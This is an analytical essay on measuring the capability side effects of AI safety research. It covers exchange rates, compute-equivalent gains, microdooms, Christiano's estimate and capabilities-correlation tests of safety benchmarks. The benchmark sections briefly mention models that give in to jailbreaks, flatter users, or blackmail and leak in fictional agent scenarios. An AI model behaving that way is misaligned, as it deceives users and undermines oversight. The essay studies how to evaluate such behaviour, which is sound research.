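If a funder is limited more by the number of researchers than by its tolerance for capability gains, it should compare projects by net value per researcher-year. Suppose λ is 2 and Y takes one researcher-year. If X takes five, it is worth 1.6 per researcher-year, against 0.9 for Y. If X takes ten, it is worth 0.8, so Y is the better use of researchers' time. The uplift ratio is the same in both cases because it doesn't include labor.

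The dispute over the minimal-externality rule is partly about scarcity. The rule's defenders treat tolerable capability gain as extremely scarce because they put it close to zero. Christiano argues that giving up 30% of safety topics would waste labor.

Compute can also be scarce. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies where a laboratory should get more computing power for safety research, and calls the problem "a quantitative form of differential technological development". The computing power can come from capability research or from the service the laboratory provides to customers. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose in total.

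Taking a unit of computing power from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But slower progress also makes customers wait for better models and for the computing power that capability research will eventually free. In Gan's main case, taking computing power from capability research reduces cumulative hazard by 0.062 per unit of lost service, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers. If customers could not use the freed computing power, the effect on hazard per unit of computing power would be the same, but the reduction per unit of lost service would be 0.111 for capability research, making it the better source again.

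Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the division of computing power before knowing how safety research works. In ten of the 13 versions of safety research that Gan tests, the research does not advance capability, and the regulator's ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best informed choice among the same options. In the versions where safety research does advance capability, the increase reaches 5.90 points in the main case. Knowing in advance whether safety research advances capability would eliminate this increase, but knowing whether it is unproductive would not reduce it at all. Learning about ΔC is therefore more valuable to this regulator than learning about ΔS.

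In Gan's model, safety research that also advances capability delays better models for customers less than other safety research does, so an informed regulator would choose more safety. This result assumes that the regulator controls how computing power is divided and that the danger ends when capability reaches its final level. An ordinary interpretability team has no such control, and nobody is obliged to spend the time its work saves on safety.

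### Gaps between safety and capability

People have formalized differential progress in several other ways. *Safety regulators* (Shovelain, 2020) lists earlier versions, including ratios of rates of progress, ratios of the work remaining, and finishing the safe technology first. Some newer proposals use the gap between safety and capability. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith measures both on one scale of AI capability. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and its safety range extends to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range.

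*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also uses subtraction. It defines the change in the gap as the growth in AI capability minus the growth in the capacity to control it, provided that both have fixed and comparable scales. This is the net measure with its sign reversed and an exchange rate of 1. At that rate, X narrows the gap by 9 and Y by 0.95, so X ranks higher. The paper notes that the equation is not evidence that capability is outpacing control, and that showing this would require measurements.

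Carlsmith's version has a threshold, which R and N lack. Suppose a developer's frontier is at 50 and its safety range reaches 51. A project that extends the range by 1 and the frontier by 3 leaves the developer with a system at 53, above the safe limit of 52. If the range had started at 60, the same project would have reduced the margin without making the system unsafe.

The safe limit may also take more work to extend as models improve. *Safety tax functions* suggests measuring safety and capability by the work needed to reach each level, and calls a fixed ratio between the two a constant safety tax. If the tax is constant, it can serve as λ. If stronger models need proportionally more safety work, a project whose ratio is acceptable today could be harmful later.

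### The value of time

Capability gains can also reduce the amount of safety research that other people do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues this using Carlsmith's model. If AI develops twice as fast, each generation of models is replaced twice as quickly, and researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. As a result, they have made less safety progress by the time AI reaches each level of capability. If the field produces ten units of safety a year, a project that brings dangerous systems forward by six months removes five units of future work. ΔS is then positive only if the project itself contributes more than five units.

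Gan's work on risk ceilings calculates the net reduction in hazard from a month's pause as mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start of the scenario, with safety research at its usual share of computing power, a month's pause reduces the total hazard of 1.386 by 0.117. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little future hazard left to reduce. A single exchange rate for the whole period would not reflect this change.

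In *A note about differential technological development*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022) rejected the common defense that a project advances safety more than capability, because such a project may still leave too little time for safety research. In his toy model, making human-level AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these and finish them quickly. The other 100 consist of four parts that can be done at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people work on it. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 shareable person-years but brings human-level AI two years closer does 90% of the work, yet makes success impossible because only 24 years remain for the parts that take 25.

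A commenter on the post pointed out that building human-level AI may also have parts that cannot be hurried. If so, a project that advances only the parts of safety and capability research that can be shared among many researchers might hardly change when human-level AI arrives. Another commenter doubted that safety requires a complete theory. If rougher methods are good enough for the next generation of models, those models might help improve the methods in time for the generation after.

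Soares regards studying a finished AI with good transparency tools as the clearest case of work that can be divided up, because many people can examine the same model at once. He thinks that finding the right concepts for understanding minds is much harder to speed up. One commenter replied that some interpretability research is also slow in this way, such as working out how to interpret Transformers at all. If that is right, the induction-head study may have saved some of the scarce years that this slower work requires, while training one more probe on one more model mostly saves person-years.

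## Finding a common unit for safety and capability

Ratios and net values of safety and capability are meaningful only if every point on a given scale is worth the same. Benchmark scores rarely meet that condition, because they depend on which test items the designers chose. If the designers add fifty easy questions that every model can answer, all the scores go up and the gaps between models shrink.

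Suppose one team improves a lie detector, P, so that it catches 95% of lies instead of 90%, and the work raises general capability by 1 point. Another team improves detector Q from 98% to 99%, with a capability gain of 0.5 points. Measured in percentage points of lies caught per point of capability, P has the better ratio, at 5 compared with 2 for Q.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines" instead. If a system succeeds with probability p, its nines of reliability are

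k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. On this scale the two detectors change places.

| | Detector P | Detector Q |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 90% → 95% | 98% → 99% |
| Nines of reliability | 1.00 → 1.30 | 1.70 → 2.00 |
| Capability gain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, safety in percentage points | 5 | 2 |
| Ratio, safety in nines | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both teams halved the number of missed lies, so they gained the same number of nines, and Q ranks higher because it raised capability by less. The logarithm reverses the order because it stretches the top of the scale, where Q is. Changing only the units, such as writing 95% as 0.95, would divide both safety gains by 100 and leave P ahead.

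The better scale depends on how much harm a missed lie does. Out of 10,000 lies, P's improvement prevents 500 misses and Q's prevents 100. If every miss does the same modest damage, percentage points are the right measure because they track the number of misses. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that a system can be reliable enough in many settings, but they argue that existential risks are different because nobody recovers from even one failure. In their simplest model, where catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate, each extra nine of reliability makes civilization last ten times longer on average.

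The value of an improvement also depends on how many lies the detector has to catch. Suppose a single missed lie is fatal and misses are independent. Over ten lies, P's chance of catching them all rises from 35% to 60%, and Q's from 82% to 90%, so P's improvement is worth more. Over fifty lies, P's chance rises from 0.5% to 8%, and Q's from 36% to 61%, so Q's improvement is worth more. To choose a scale, we would have to know how many dangerous lies the model will tell.

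High reliability is also hard to measure. In a test with 200 lies, Q's misses would fall from four to two, which could easily happen by chance. A detector that made no mistakes in the test would score an infinite number of nines.

### Standard deviations across models

Researchers can instead compare a gain with the differences among existing models. They would test a few dozen models for safety and for general capability, combining many benchmarks into one capability score. They would then divide each gain by the standard deviation of the models' scores on that measure, which is how widely the scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 10 points for catching lies and 20 for capability, P's 5-point gain in catching lies is 0.5 standard deviations, and its 1-point gain in capability is 0.05.

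This works for any pair of tests and shows whether a gain is large compared with the differences between real models. But the result depends on which models are in the pool. Adding several very weak ones might double the spread, which would halve P's gain even though P hasn't changed. The method also doesn't help to choose between points and nines, since it divides P's and Q's safety gains by the same number. And there is no reason to think that one standard deviation of safety makes up for one of capability.

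### Training compute

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has a natural scale and is closely connected with general capability. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to use a web browser. The paper's unit is the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the technique would need to match the first model's performance with it. A value of 5 means that the technique helps as much as training with five times the compute.

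Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments. One case is a checker that picks the best of many answers to a mathematics problem. Having people grade each step of the reasoning, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times the compute of a smaller one had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the improvement was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. A probe that chose the most truthful of several answers could be assessed in the same way, so the unit is well suited to measuring the capability side effects of interpretability.

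The result depends heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT's gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on a few other language benchmarks, and nothing on many others. They consider the first figure too optimistic because it comes from human preferences, which InstructGPT was trained directly to satisfy. They also warn that a gain on one benchmark is usually narrower than the gain from more training, which tends to help with everything.

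Because the gains are multipliers, a technique that does nothing scores 1, not 0. The logarithm of the gain, which is 0 for such a technique, is therefore better suited to a ratio or a net value. Even so, the logarithms of separate gains may not add up to the logarithm of the combined gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with various improvements, separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but the actual gain was 7.9. So if two interpretability findings each save compute, adding their separate effects may count part of the saving twice.

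The gain can also change with the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated a ratio of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Most of the smaller improvements they tested did not become more valuable with scale in this way. A discovery like H3, tested on a model of 125 million parameters, could therefore be worth much more in a large model, or about the same. Gundlach and colleagues add that the measured rate of progress depends on the older design chosen for comparison.

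Compute-equivalent gain fails as a unit for safety. Davidson and colleagues point out that a very high gain may mean only that extra compute hardly improves the score. Safety methods are most useful for problems that ordinary progress does not solve, and for those problems the gain tends toward infinity. For example, if no amount of additional training would make a model stop lying, a method that stops it has no equivalent in compute.

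### What a developer gives up for safety

Safety measures also use compute or reduce performance. Suppose a developer checks its model's answers with a second model, which adds 10% to the cost of running the system, and a probe that catches just as many lies adds only 1%. The probe is worth the difference, 9% of the original running cost. Hendrycks and Mazeika think today's research can influence future systems by lowering such costs, since developers will weigh the cost of each safety feature against its benefit.

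Prices in this sense reflect whether anyone will use a method, which benchmarks don't measure. Adversarial training, for example, does well on robustness tests but badly on price. However, the amount a developer will pay reflects the damage it expects to suffer itself, which may be small compared with the damage to everyone else. A developer that no longer spends 9% on checking can also spend it on a larger model, so the same saving could be counted as a gain in either safety or capability. Finally, prices don't help in judging a method that does something previously impossible, because there is no earlier cost to compare it with.

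### Months of progress

If the worry is that capability will arrive before safety is ready, the obvious unit is time. A compute-equivalent gain converts into months if we know how fast compute is growing. For a gain of g and growth by a factor of r each year,

months = 12 × log(g) / log(r)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that "effective" training compute, which combines additional hardware with better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold if improvements made after the main training run are included. For algorithms alone, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language has halved about every eight months since 2012. An interpretability finding with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 would then be worth a little under one month of progress at the tenfold rate, about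 0.6 months at the thirtyfold rate, and 2.1 months at the rate for algorithms alone.

The faster rates are better for predicting when a dangerous model will arrive because they include everything that drives capability. They also make each finding look less important, since the field would have made the same progress quickly without it.

The conversion assumes that nobody else would have made the discovery. If another team would have made it six months later, most of the speed-up disappears after six months. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal from the time of GPT-2, calls this the best argument for not worrying much about capability side effects. Its author had avoided some ambitious projects for fear of advancing capabilities, but someone else always did them soon afterward. Conjecture considers the argument dangerous and thinks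 the harm is much greater than it may appear.

Some side effects have no compute equivalent but can still be expressed in time. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is training on human ratings) guessed that a 2 to 5% rise in total AI investment might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The same person guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. These guesses are rough, but they are easier to dispute than a claim that releasing ChatGPT "accelerated the race".

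A month of progress is less well defined for safety because nobody has a safety trend line comparable to the one for compute. It can only mean whatever the field would otherwise have achieved in a month. Soares's objection also applies, because a month saved on work that many people can share may be worth little if another part of the problem takes 25 years.

### The probability of catastrophe

In principle, the best unit is the probability of catastrophe, because that is what people who fear AI care about. Safety and capability effects can both be measured in it, so no separate exchange rate is needed. If a project lowers the probability by 30 in a million through better safety methods and raises it by 10 in a million through faster capability progress, its net effect is a reduction of 20 in a million.

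*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a unit of this kind, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. One of its models assumes that early recruits matter most and that expanding the safety workforce to an ideal size of 100,000 would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. In that model, one additional career averts 49 microdooms. A second model assumes that the risk falls linearly, by 10 percentage points as the workforce grows from 350 to 10,000, so each additional career averts 10. A third assumes that 10% of the people have 90% of the impact, in which case a typical professional averts between 10 and 270.

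These figures follow from the assumed reductions in risk, which nobody has measured. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a calculation by an undergraduate, acknowledges this. It estimates that the whole field of about 1,100 people reduces the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on how much the risk is assumed to fall each time the total amount of research doubles. The author later acknowledged errors in other inputs, which are not the source of this hundredfold uncertainty, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.

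A reader objected that the calculation left out the possibility that safety research does net harm, for example by making AI easier to sell. The author suggested adding a 10% chance that each doubling of staff raises the risk by 10%, alongside a 90% chance that it lowers the risk by 10%, which would make the expected reduction 8%. A harmful side effect is easy to include once everything is in this unit, but the 10% chance is as much a guess as the other numbers.

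### Christiano's estimate in months

In his reply to Conjecture, Christiano estimated that the harm from safety work's side effects is 1 to 10% of the work's value. He compared months of faster capability progress with months of faster safety progress. He assumed that safety researchers make up 1 to 10% of all AI researchers (A), that they advance capabilities 10% as much as they would if they tried (B), and that a month of faster capability progress does 10 times as much harm as a month of faster safety progress does good (C).

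In a year, the safety field produces a year of safety progress. Suppose A is 10%, so that if everyone in the field switched to capability research, they would contribute about a tenth of that year's capability progress. If B is also 10%, the side effects of their safety work contribute a tenth of that amount, which is 1% of a year's capability progress, or between three and four days. If C is 10, each day of capability progress does as much harm as ten days of safety progress does good. The harm then equals about 36 days of safety work, or 10% of the benefit. In general, the harm as a share of the benefit is A × B × C.

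| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

With Christiano's value for B, side effects do minor harm. At B = 1, the harm ranges from noticeable to large enough to cancel the whole benefit of safety research. At B = 10, safety research at best does as much harm as good, and at worst ten times as much.

Christiano calls B the most substantive disagreement because he thinks many people in the safety community have a value near 1 in mind, and often something like 10 for the alignment work they consider good. Raising B from 0.1 to 10 changes the result a hundredfold, while his whole range for A changes it only tenfold.

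B can be above 1 for particular projects, which means that people advance capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose. Thousands of capability researchers may be pursuing the same few ideas, and someone who finds out how a network works may give them a new one. The study of induction heads could have had a B well above 1 if H3's designers depended on it, even if most interpretability papers have a B close to zero. Christiano's 10% is an average, but a researcher choosing a project needs the figure for that project.

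A is also uncertain, although people can estimate it by counting staff. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* cites an analysis from September 2025 that found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff in AI safety. If only the technical staff count, A = 1% implies 60,000 AI researchers in total, and A = 10% implies 6,000.

Christiano's own estimate fell to about 1% partly because he corrected a mismatch between C and the rest of the calculation. Setting C to 10 treats safety research as only a tenth of everything that reduces the risk, but the rest of the calculation treats capability research as the only cause of AI progress. He put capability research's real share below 30%, and multiplying by 0.3 reduces the range from 1–10% to 0.3–3%.

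### What the exchange rate depends on

If both sides are in months, C is the exchange rate, λ. Projects whose safety and capability effects are in different units also need an exchange rate. *Dual-useness is a ratio* argues that most alignment techniques both shorten the time until powerful AI and improve the chance that it turns out well, so people should compare the two amounts instead of labeling a technique as either safety or capability. To decide whether a 0.1-point better chance of success justifies a week's acceleration, we still have to know how much a week is worth.

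In Christiano's account, C depends mainly on how much besides safety research is making AI less dangerous. If capability arrives a month sooner, safety researchers lose a month, but so do people working on laws, security and anything else that helps society prepare. If safety research is one of ten equally important kinds of work, C is about 10, and if it is one of a hundred, C is about 100. Christiano thought C had been much lower in the past, when there was little useful preparation to cut short, and expected it to rise as more of the world responded to AI.

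Others might not agree that C is always positive. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage* estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50% more if powerful AI arrives after a medium length of time than if it arrives soon, and 55 to 90% more than if it arrives late. An early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. By these estimates, speeding AI up by a month could be harmful if powerful AI is close and beneficial if it is far away. Gan's model also has a point after which a pause does more harm than good, though for a different reason.

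There is no good estimate of C. Christiano calls his figure of 10 a reasonable, conservative guess. Measuring C would require knowing the harm of a month's acceleration and the benefit of a month of safety research, and the latter could plausibly vary a hundredfold. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, an earlier paper by Gooen and Shovelain, sets a limit on how much knowledge about building general AI a project could produce for each unit of knowledge about making it safe. That limit is the inverse of an exchange rate, so choosing it raises the same problem. The project proposal from the GPT-2 period reports no known systematic study of the tradeoff and suggests that one to four people spend up to two years on one. It also expresses a worry that researchers were unconcerned about side effects because they wanted to continue their own work.

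### Doing without a unit

Approving only work that improves one side without making the other worse avoids the need for an exchange rate. If less capability counts as better, model B beats model A on safety and model C on capability. These comparisons depend only on the order of the scores, so they hold for percentages, nines or any other scale that preserves that order.

A comparison without a common unit cannot settle most of the disputed cases, because the work in them raises both safety and capability. Model D does this, and so did the induction-head study, if it has helped safety researchers at all. InstructGPT made a model more willing to do what people ask and also more useful. A cautious researcher following the minimal-externality rule would avoid such work, but a comparison without a unit gives no reason to avoid it or pursue it. The comparison favors a lie detector if we count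 only its direct effects, but it is inconclusive once we include even a slight chance that an engineer will learn something from the published paper.

Comparing two improvements is even harder, because the size of each gain matters. In percentage points, P has both the larger safety gain and the larger capability gain, so the method cannot rank P and Q. In nines, their safety gains are equal and Q has the smaller capability gain, so Q ranks higher.

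People who disagree about the exchange rate may still agree on limits for it. If everyone puts λ somewhere between 2 and 20, they can approve any project whose ratio is above 20, reject any with a capability gain and a ratio below 2, and argue about the rest, including Model D at 7.5. In Christiano's terms, the average ratio for safety research is 1/(A × B) months of safety per month of capability. With A at 10%, the ratio is 100 if B is 0.1, which passes at every exchange rate in the range, and 1 if B is 10, which fails at every rate in the range. In these two cases, the verdict depends on B and not on C.

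## Testing whether a safety measure only tracks capability

In Hendrycks and Mazeika's chart of image classifiers, anomaly detection improves as ImageNet accuracy improves. They measure detection by AUROC, which here is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

Extending the line to 100% accuracy gives an AUROC of only about 88%. If the trend held that far, a classifier that never mislabeled an ImageNet picture would still rank about 12 in every 100 such pairs the wrong way round. This estimate is rough, because the trend may not stay linear near 100% accuracy, but it suggests that raising accuracy alone will not solve the problem. Researchers need methods that detect more anomalies at the same accuracy.

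Some techniques that raise capability even make detection worse. One example, from a list of safety research areas that Hendrycks co-wrote, is mixup, a common training method that blends pairs of images.

### From many benchmarks to one score

In 2024, Ren and colleagues turned this kind of chart into a general test. Language models have no single equivalent of ImageNet accuracy, so the team first had to construct a capability score. They took 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics, and collected scores for 27 base models (trained only to predict text) and 26 chat models (trained further to follow instructions). They analyzed the two groups separately, in four steps:

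1. They arranged the results in a matrix, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its row of B multiplied by these weights.
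4. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

With only two benchmarks that tend to rise together, the component would give each a weight of 1/√2. A model one standard deviation above average on both would then score 2/√2, or about 1.4, on capability. In the real data, the chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Each score is only relative to the other models in the sample.

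The last step uses only the order of the models. If there are no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. It would be 80% whether the safety scores ran from 20 to 90 or from 60 to 61. Ren and colleagues therefore look at the slope as well. They worry most about benchmarks with both a high correlation and a steep slope, because a developer can gain a lot of apparent safety on them by training a larger model.

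The first principal component explained 78.3% of the variance in the base models' benchmark scores and 70.8% in the chat models'. A single number therefore captures most of the variation in these scores, but it misses nearly 30% among the chat models.

### What the study found in 2024

Whether a correlation counts as high depends on the comparison. Among the chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They gave no formula for this threshold, though it is almost two standard deviations below that average. A safety measure's correlation with the capability score can also be compared with those of the 12 capability benchmarks used to build the score. Their correlations ranged from 61.5% for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to 89.7% for a medical exam.

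The results for chat models were as follows. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervision of models that know more than their supervisors | GPQA | 77.7% |
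| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Lack of bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Lack of bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Ethical behavior in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
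| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

(The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, MMLU, rather than with the capability score.)

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. MT-Bench, which uses a language model instead of human judges to grade conversations, correlated more closely with the capability score than MATH did, even though MATH was one of the benchmarks used to compute that score. This fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier warning that people prefer smarter models.

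Negative correlations with capability are harder to interpret. Stronger models know more about weapons, so they score worse on WMDP. Ren and colleagues conclude that this benchmark is not prone to safetywashing, since making a model more capable does not improve its score. But the benchmark still mostly tracks capability, because its ranking of models is close to the capability ranking reversed. Before anyone removes dangerous knowledge from a model, its WMDP score adds little information to its capability score.

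With 26 models, the correlations in the middle of the range are also imprecise. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to almost 70%. They are not independent, because eight of them are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. The study is good evidence that ETHICS and WMDP are at opposite ends of the range, but weak evidence that a benchmark at 33% belongs in a different category from one at 46%.

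### How the choice of metric changes the result

Calibration shows how much depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is a common measure of it, and lower is better. For a model that is right with probability p and always states the same confidence c, the score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

For a model that always gives the same confidence, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a term that depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 95% confidence, and another is right 95% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. Both are off by 35 points, but the first has a Brier score of 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36 and the second has 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks much better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and performance on the Brier score among chat models. When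 they used the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which leaves out the accuracy term, the correlation was 20.1%.

Using the Brier score does little harm when a researcher compares two calibration methods on the same model, because accuracy stays about the same. Ren and colleagues would still rather have benchmarks that exclude capability by design than rely on researchers to keep to such comparisons. They point to research on corrupted images, where early metrics corrected for a model's general accuracy but later work gradually stopped using them.

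Ren and colleagues included no interpretability benchmarks in their study. They left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks, so their results do not show whether a lie detector's score mostly tracks capability. To find out, someone would have to train the same kind of probe on dozens of models and rank the models by the probe's AUROC.

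### Two directions of influence

For each research area on their list, Hendrycks and his co-author ask how far progress in general capabilities would help with the problem, and how far progress on the problem would help general capabilities. The capabilities correlation is relevant only to the first question. It compares finished models that differ in size, data and training, so it cannot show how applying a safety method affects a model's capability.

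The correlation is indirect evidence even on the first question, because the companies with the strongest models may also spend the most on safety training. That could produce a high correlation even if capability by itself did nothing for safety.

The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways:

| | The safety work adds little or no capability | The safety work adds capability |
|---|---|---|
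| More capable models do better on the safety measure | A lie-detecting probe on a frozen model | Training on human ratings of answers |
| More capable models do no better, or do worse | Trojan detection | The induction-head study |

Human ratings are in the top right because training on them can make a model smarter. Trojan detection is the opposite case. Hendrycks and his co-author know of no way that making models more accurate affects planting or finding trojans, and they consider the methods too specialized to help with much else.

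The induction-head study is in the bottom right because greater capability has generally made models harder to understand, while work on understanding them contributed to H3. The list describes a progression from decision trees, which people can read, to modern vision networks, which are more opaque than the networks they replaced. Before H3 appeared, the same list included the claim that transparency research was having no impact on capability research, so a single publication can make an answer to the second question out of date.

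A probe on a frozen model may work better when the model is more capable, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model's scores on capability benchmarks stay the same. Hendrycks and his co-author make this argument about anomaly detection and calibration, where many methods extract better anomaly or confidence scores from a fixed model. They base the argument on how the methods work rather than on measurements.

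The capabilities correlation is a particularly poor way to judge a new probe. Suppose an existing type of probe has an AUROC of 70% on a small model, 80% on a medium one and 90% on a large one, and a new type reaches 78%, 86% and 94%. Both types have a capabilities correlation of 100%, because each scores higher the more capable the model is. The new type is better on every model, but a rank correlation misses this because it depends only on the order of the scores. We can detect the improvement by comparing the two types on the same model.

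### Whether a high correlation is a reason to work on something else

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves with capability, later models will probably have more of it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. They also count it as a success when a new technique makes a safety property improve with scale. For example, if a widely used training method made robustness rise with capability, researchers could leave robustness to the companies that build larger models.

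A property may improve with each generation of models and still level off below what safety requires, as anomaly detection in the chart would if it stopped improving at an AUROC of 88%. The improvement may also come too late, if probes become reliable only on models larger than the first dangerous one. Researchers who agree that a measure tracks capability can therefore still disagree about whether to work on it, depending on how much they expect it to have improved by the time it is needed.

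### Newer models

The 2024 figures cover open models of that period, such as Llama 3, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon. Ren and colleagues mostly excluded closed models for technical reasons, but in an appendix they added GPT-4o, which was clearly more capable than all the others.

The correlations can also shift as models change. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more human misconceptions, but that the trend reversed with still larger models. A researcher who calculated the correlation early enough would have concluded that TruthfulQA was hard to use for safetywashing.

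*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repeat on newer models. The researchers ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each one is unsafe. The correlation with MMLU was 71% when models were scored by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. It was 16% when they were scored only on how many harmless records they recognized as harmless, though it had been 85% by that same measure on the first nine models tested.

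A small sample misled them in another case too. Among seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless records seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they repeatedly drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50% in either direction. Anyone who follows Ren and colleagues' advice to publish a new benchmark's capabilities correlation should also publish the number of models behind it.

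Wang and colleagues also combined MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, into a simple capability score. The score had a 60% correlation with success at retail customer-service tasks across 20 models. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −44% across 21 models, but −16% after the team added 19 more. The change could be due to chance. Models with similar capability often differed in safety depending on which company made them, and the average correlation between capability and safety within companies was fairly close to zero. We would expect this if safety depended largely on how each developer trains its models, though the study cannot establish the cause.

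A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest score on GPQA. If weak models score as safer because they fail, the correlation with capability will be lower than it would be for a measure of willingness to do harm. A low or negative correlation may then wrongly suggest that the benchmark measures a safety property separate from capability.

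*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined AI agents are toward dangerous behavior. It reports a correlation of only about 10% between its safety score and a model's LMArena rating, which it uses as a measure of general capability. LMArena was formerly called Chatbot Arena, and Ren and colleagues included it in their study because people used it to measure alignment. The use of the same rating to measure both capability and alignment supports their complaint about it.

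### Is there a single general capability?

The test assumes that one number can represent general capability, and some later work supports this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, close to the figures from 2024.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the pattern may be weakening. Krakauer applied principal component analysis to the scores of models from successive periods on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance. Among four released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length had arrived, it explained 64%. A second component seemed to separate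 long reasoning from broad recall. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm this, and also points out that mixing old and new models inflates the correlations between benchmarks, because newer models tend to score higher on all of them.

If capability has split into two components, a low capabilities correlation is less reassuring. A safety benchmark could correlate weakly with the first component but strongly with the second. Someone could then raise the safety score by improving long reasoning, and the test would not detect it. Researchers could guard against this by checking each safety benchmark against several components.

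*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, makes a different criticism, arguing that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several distinct capabilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. This statistical model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks better than methods based on size trends.

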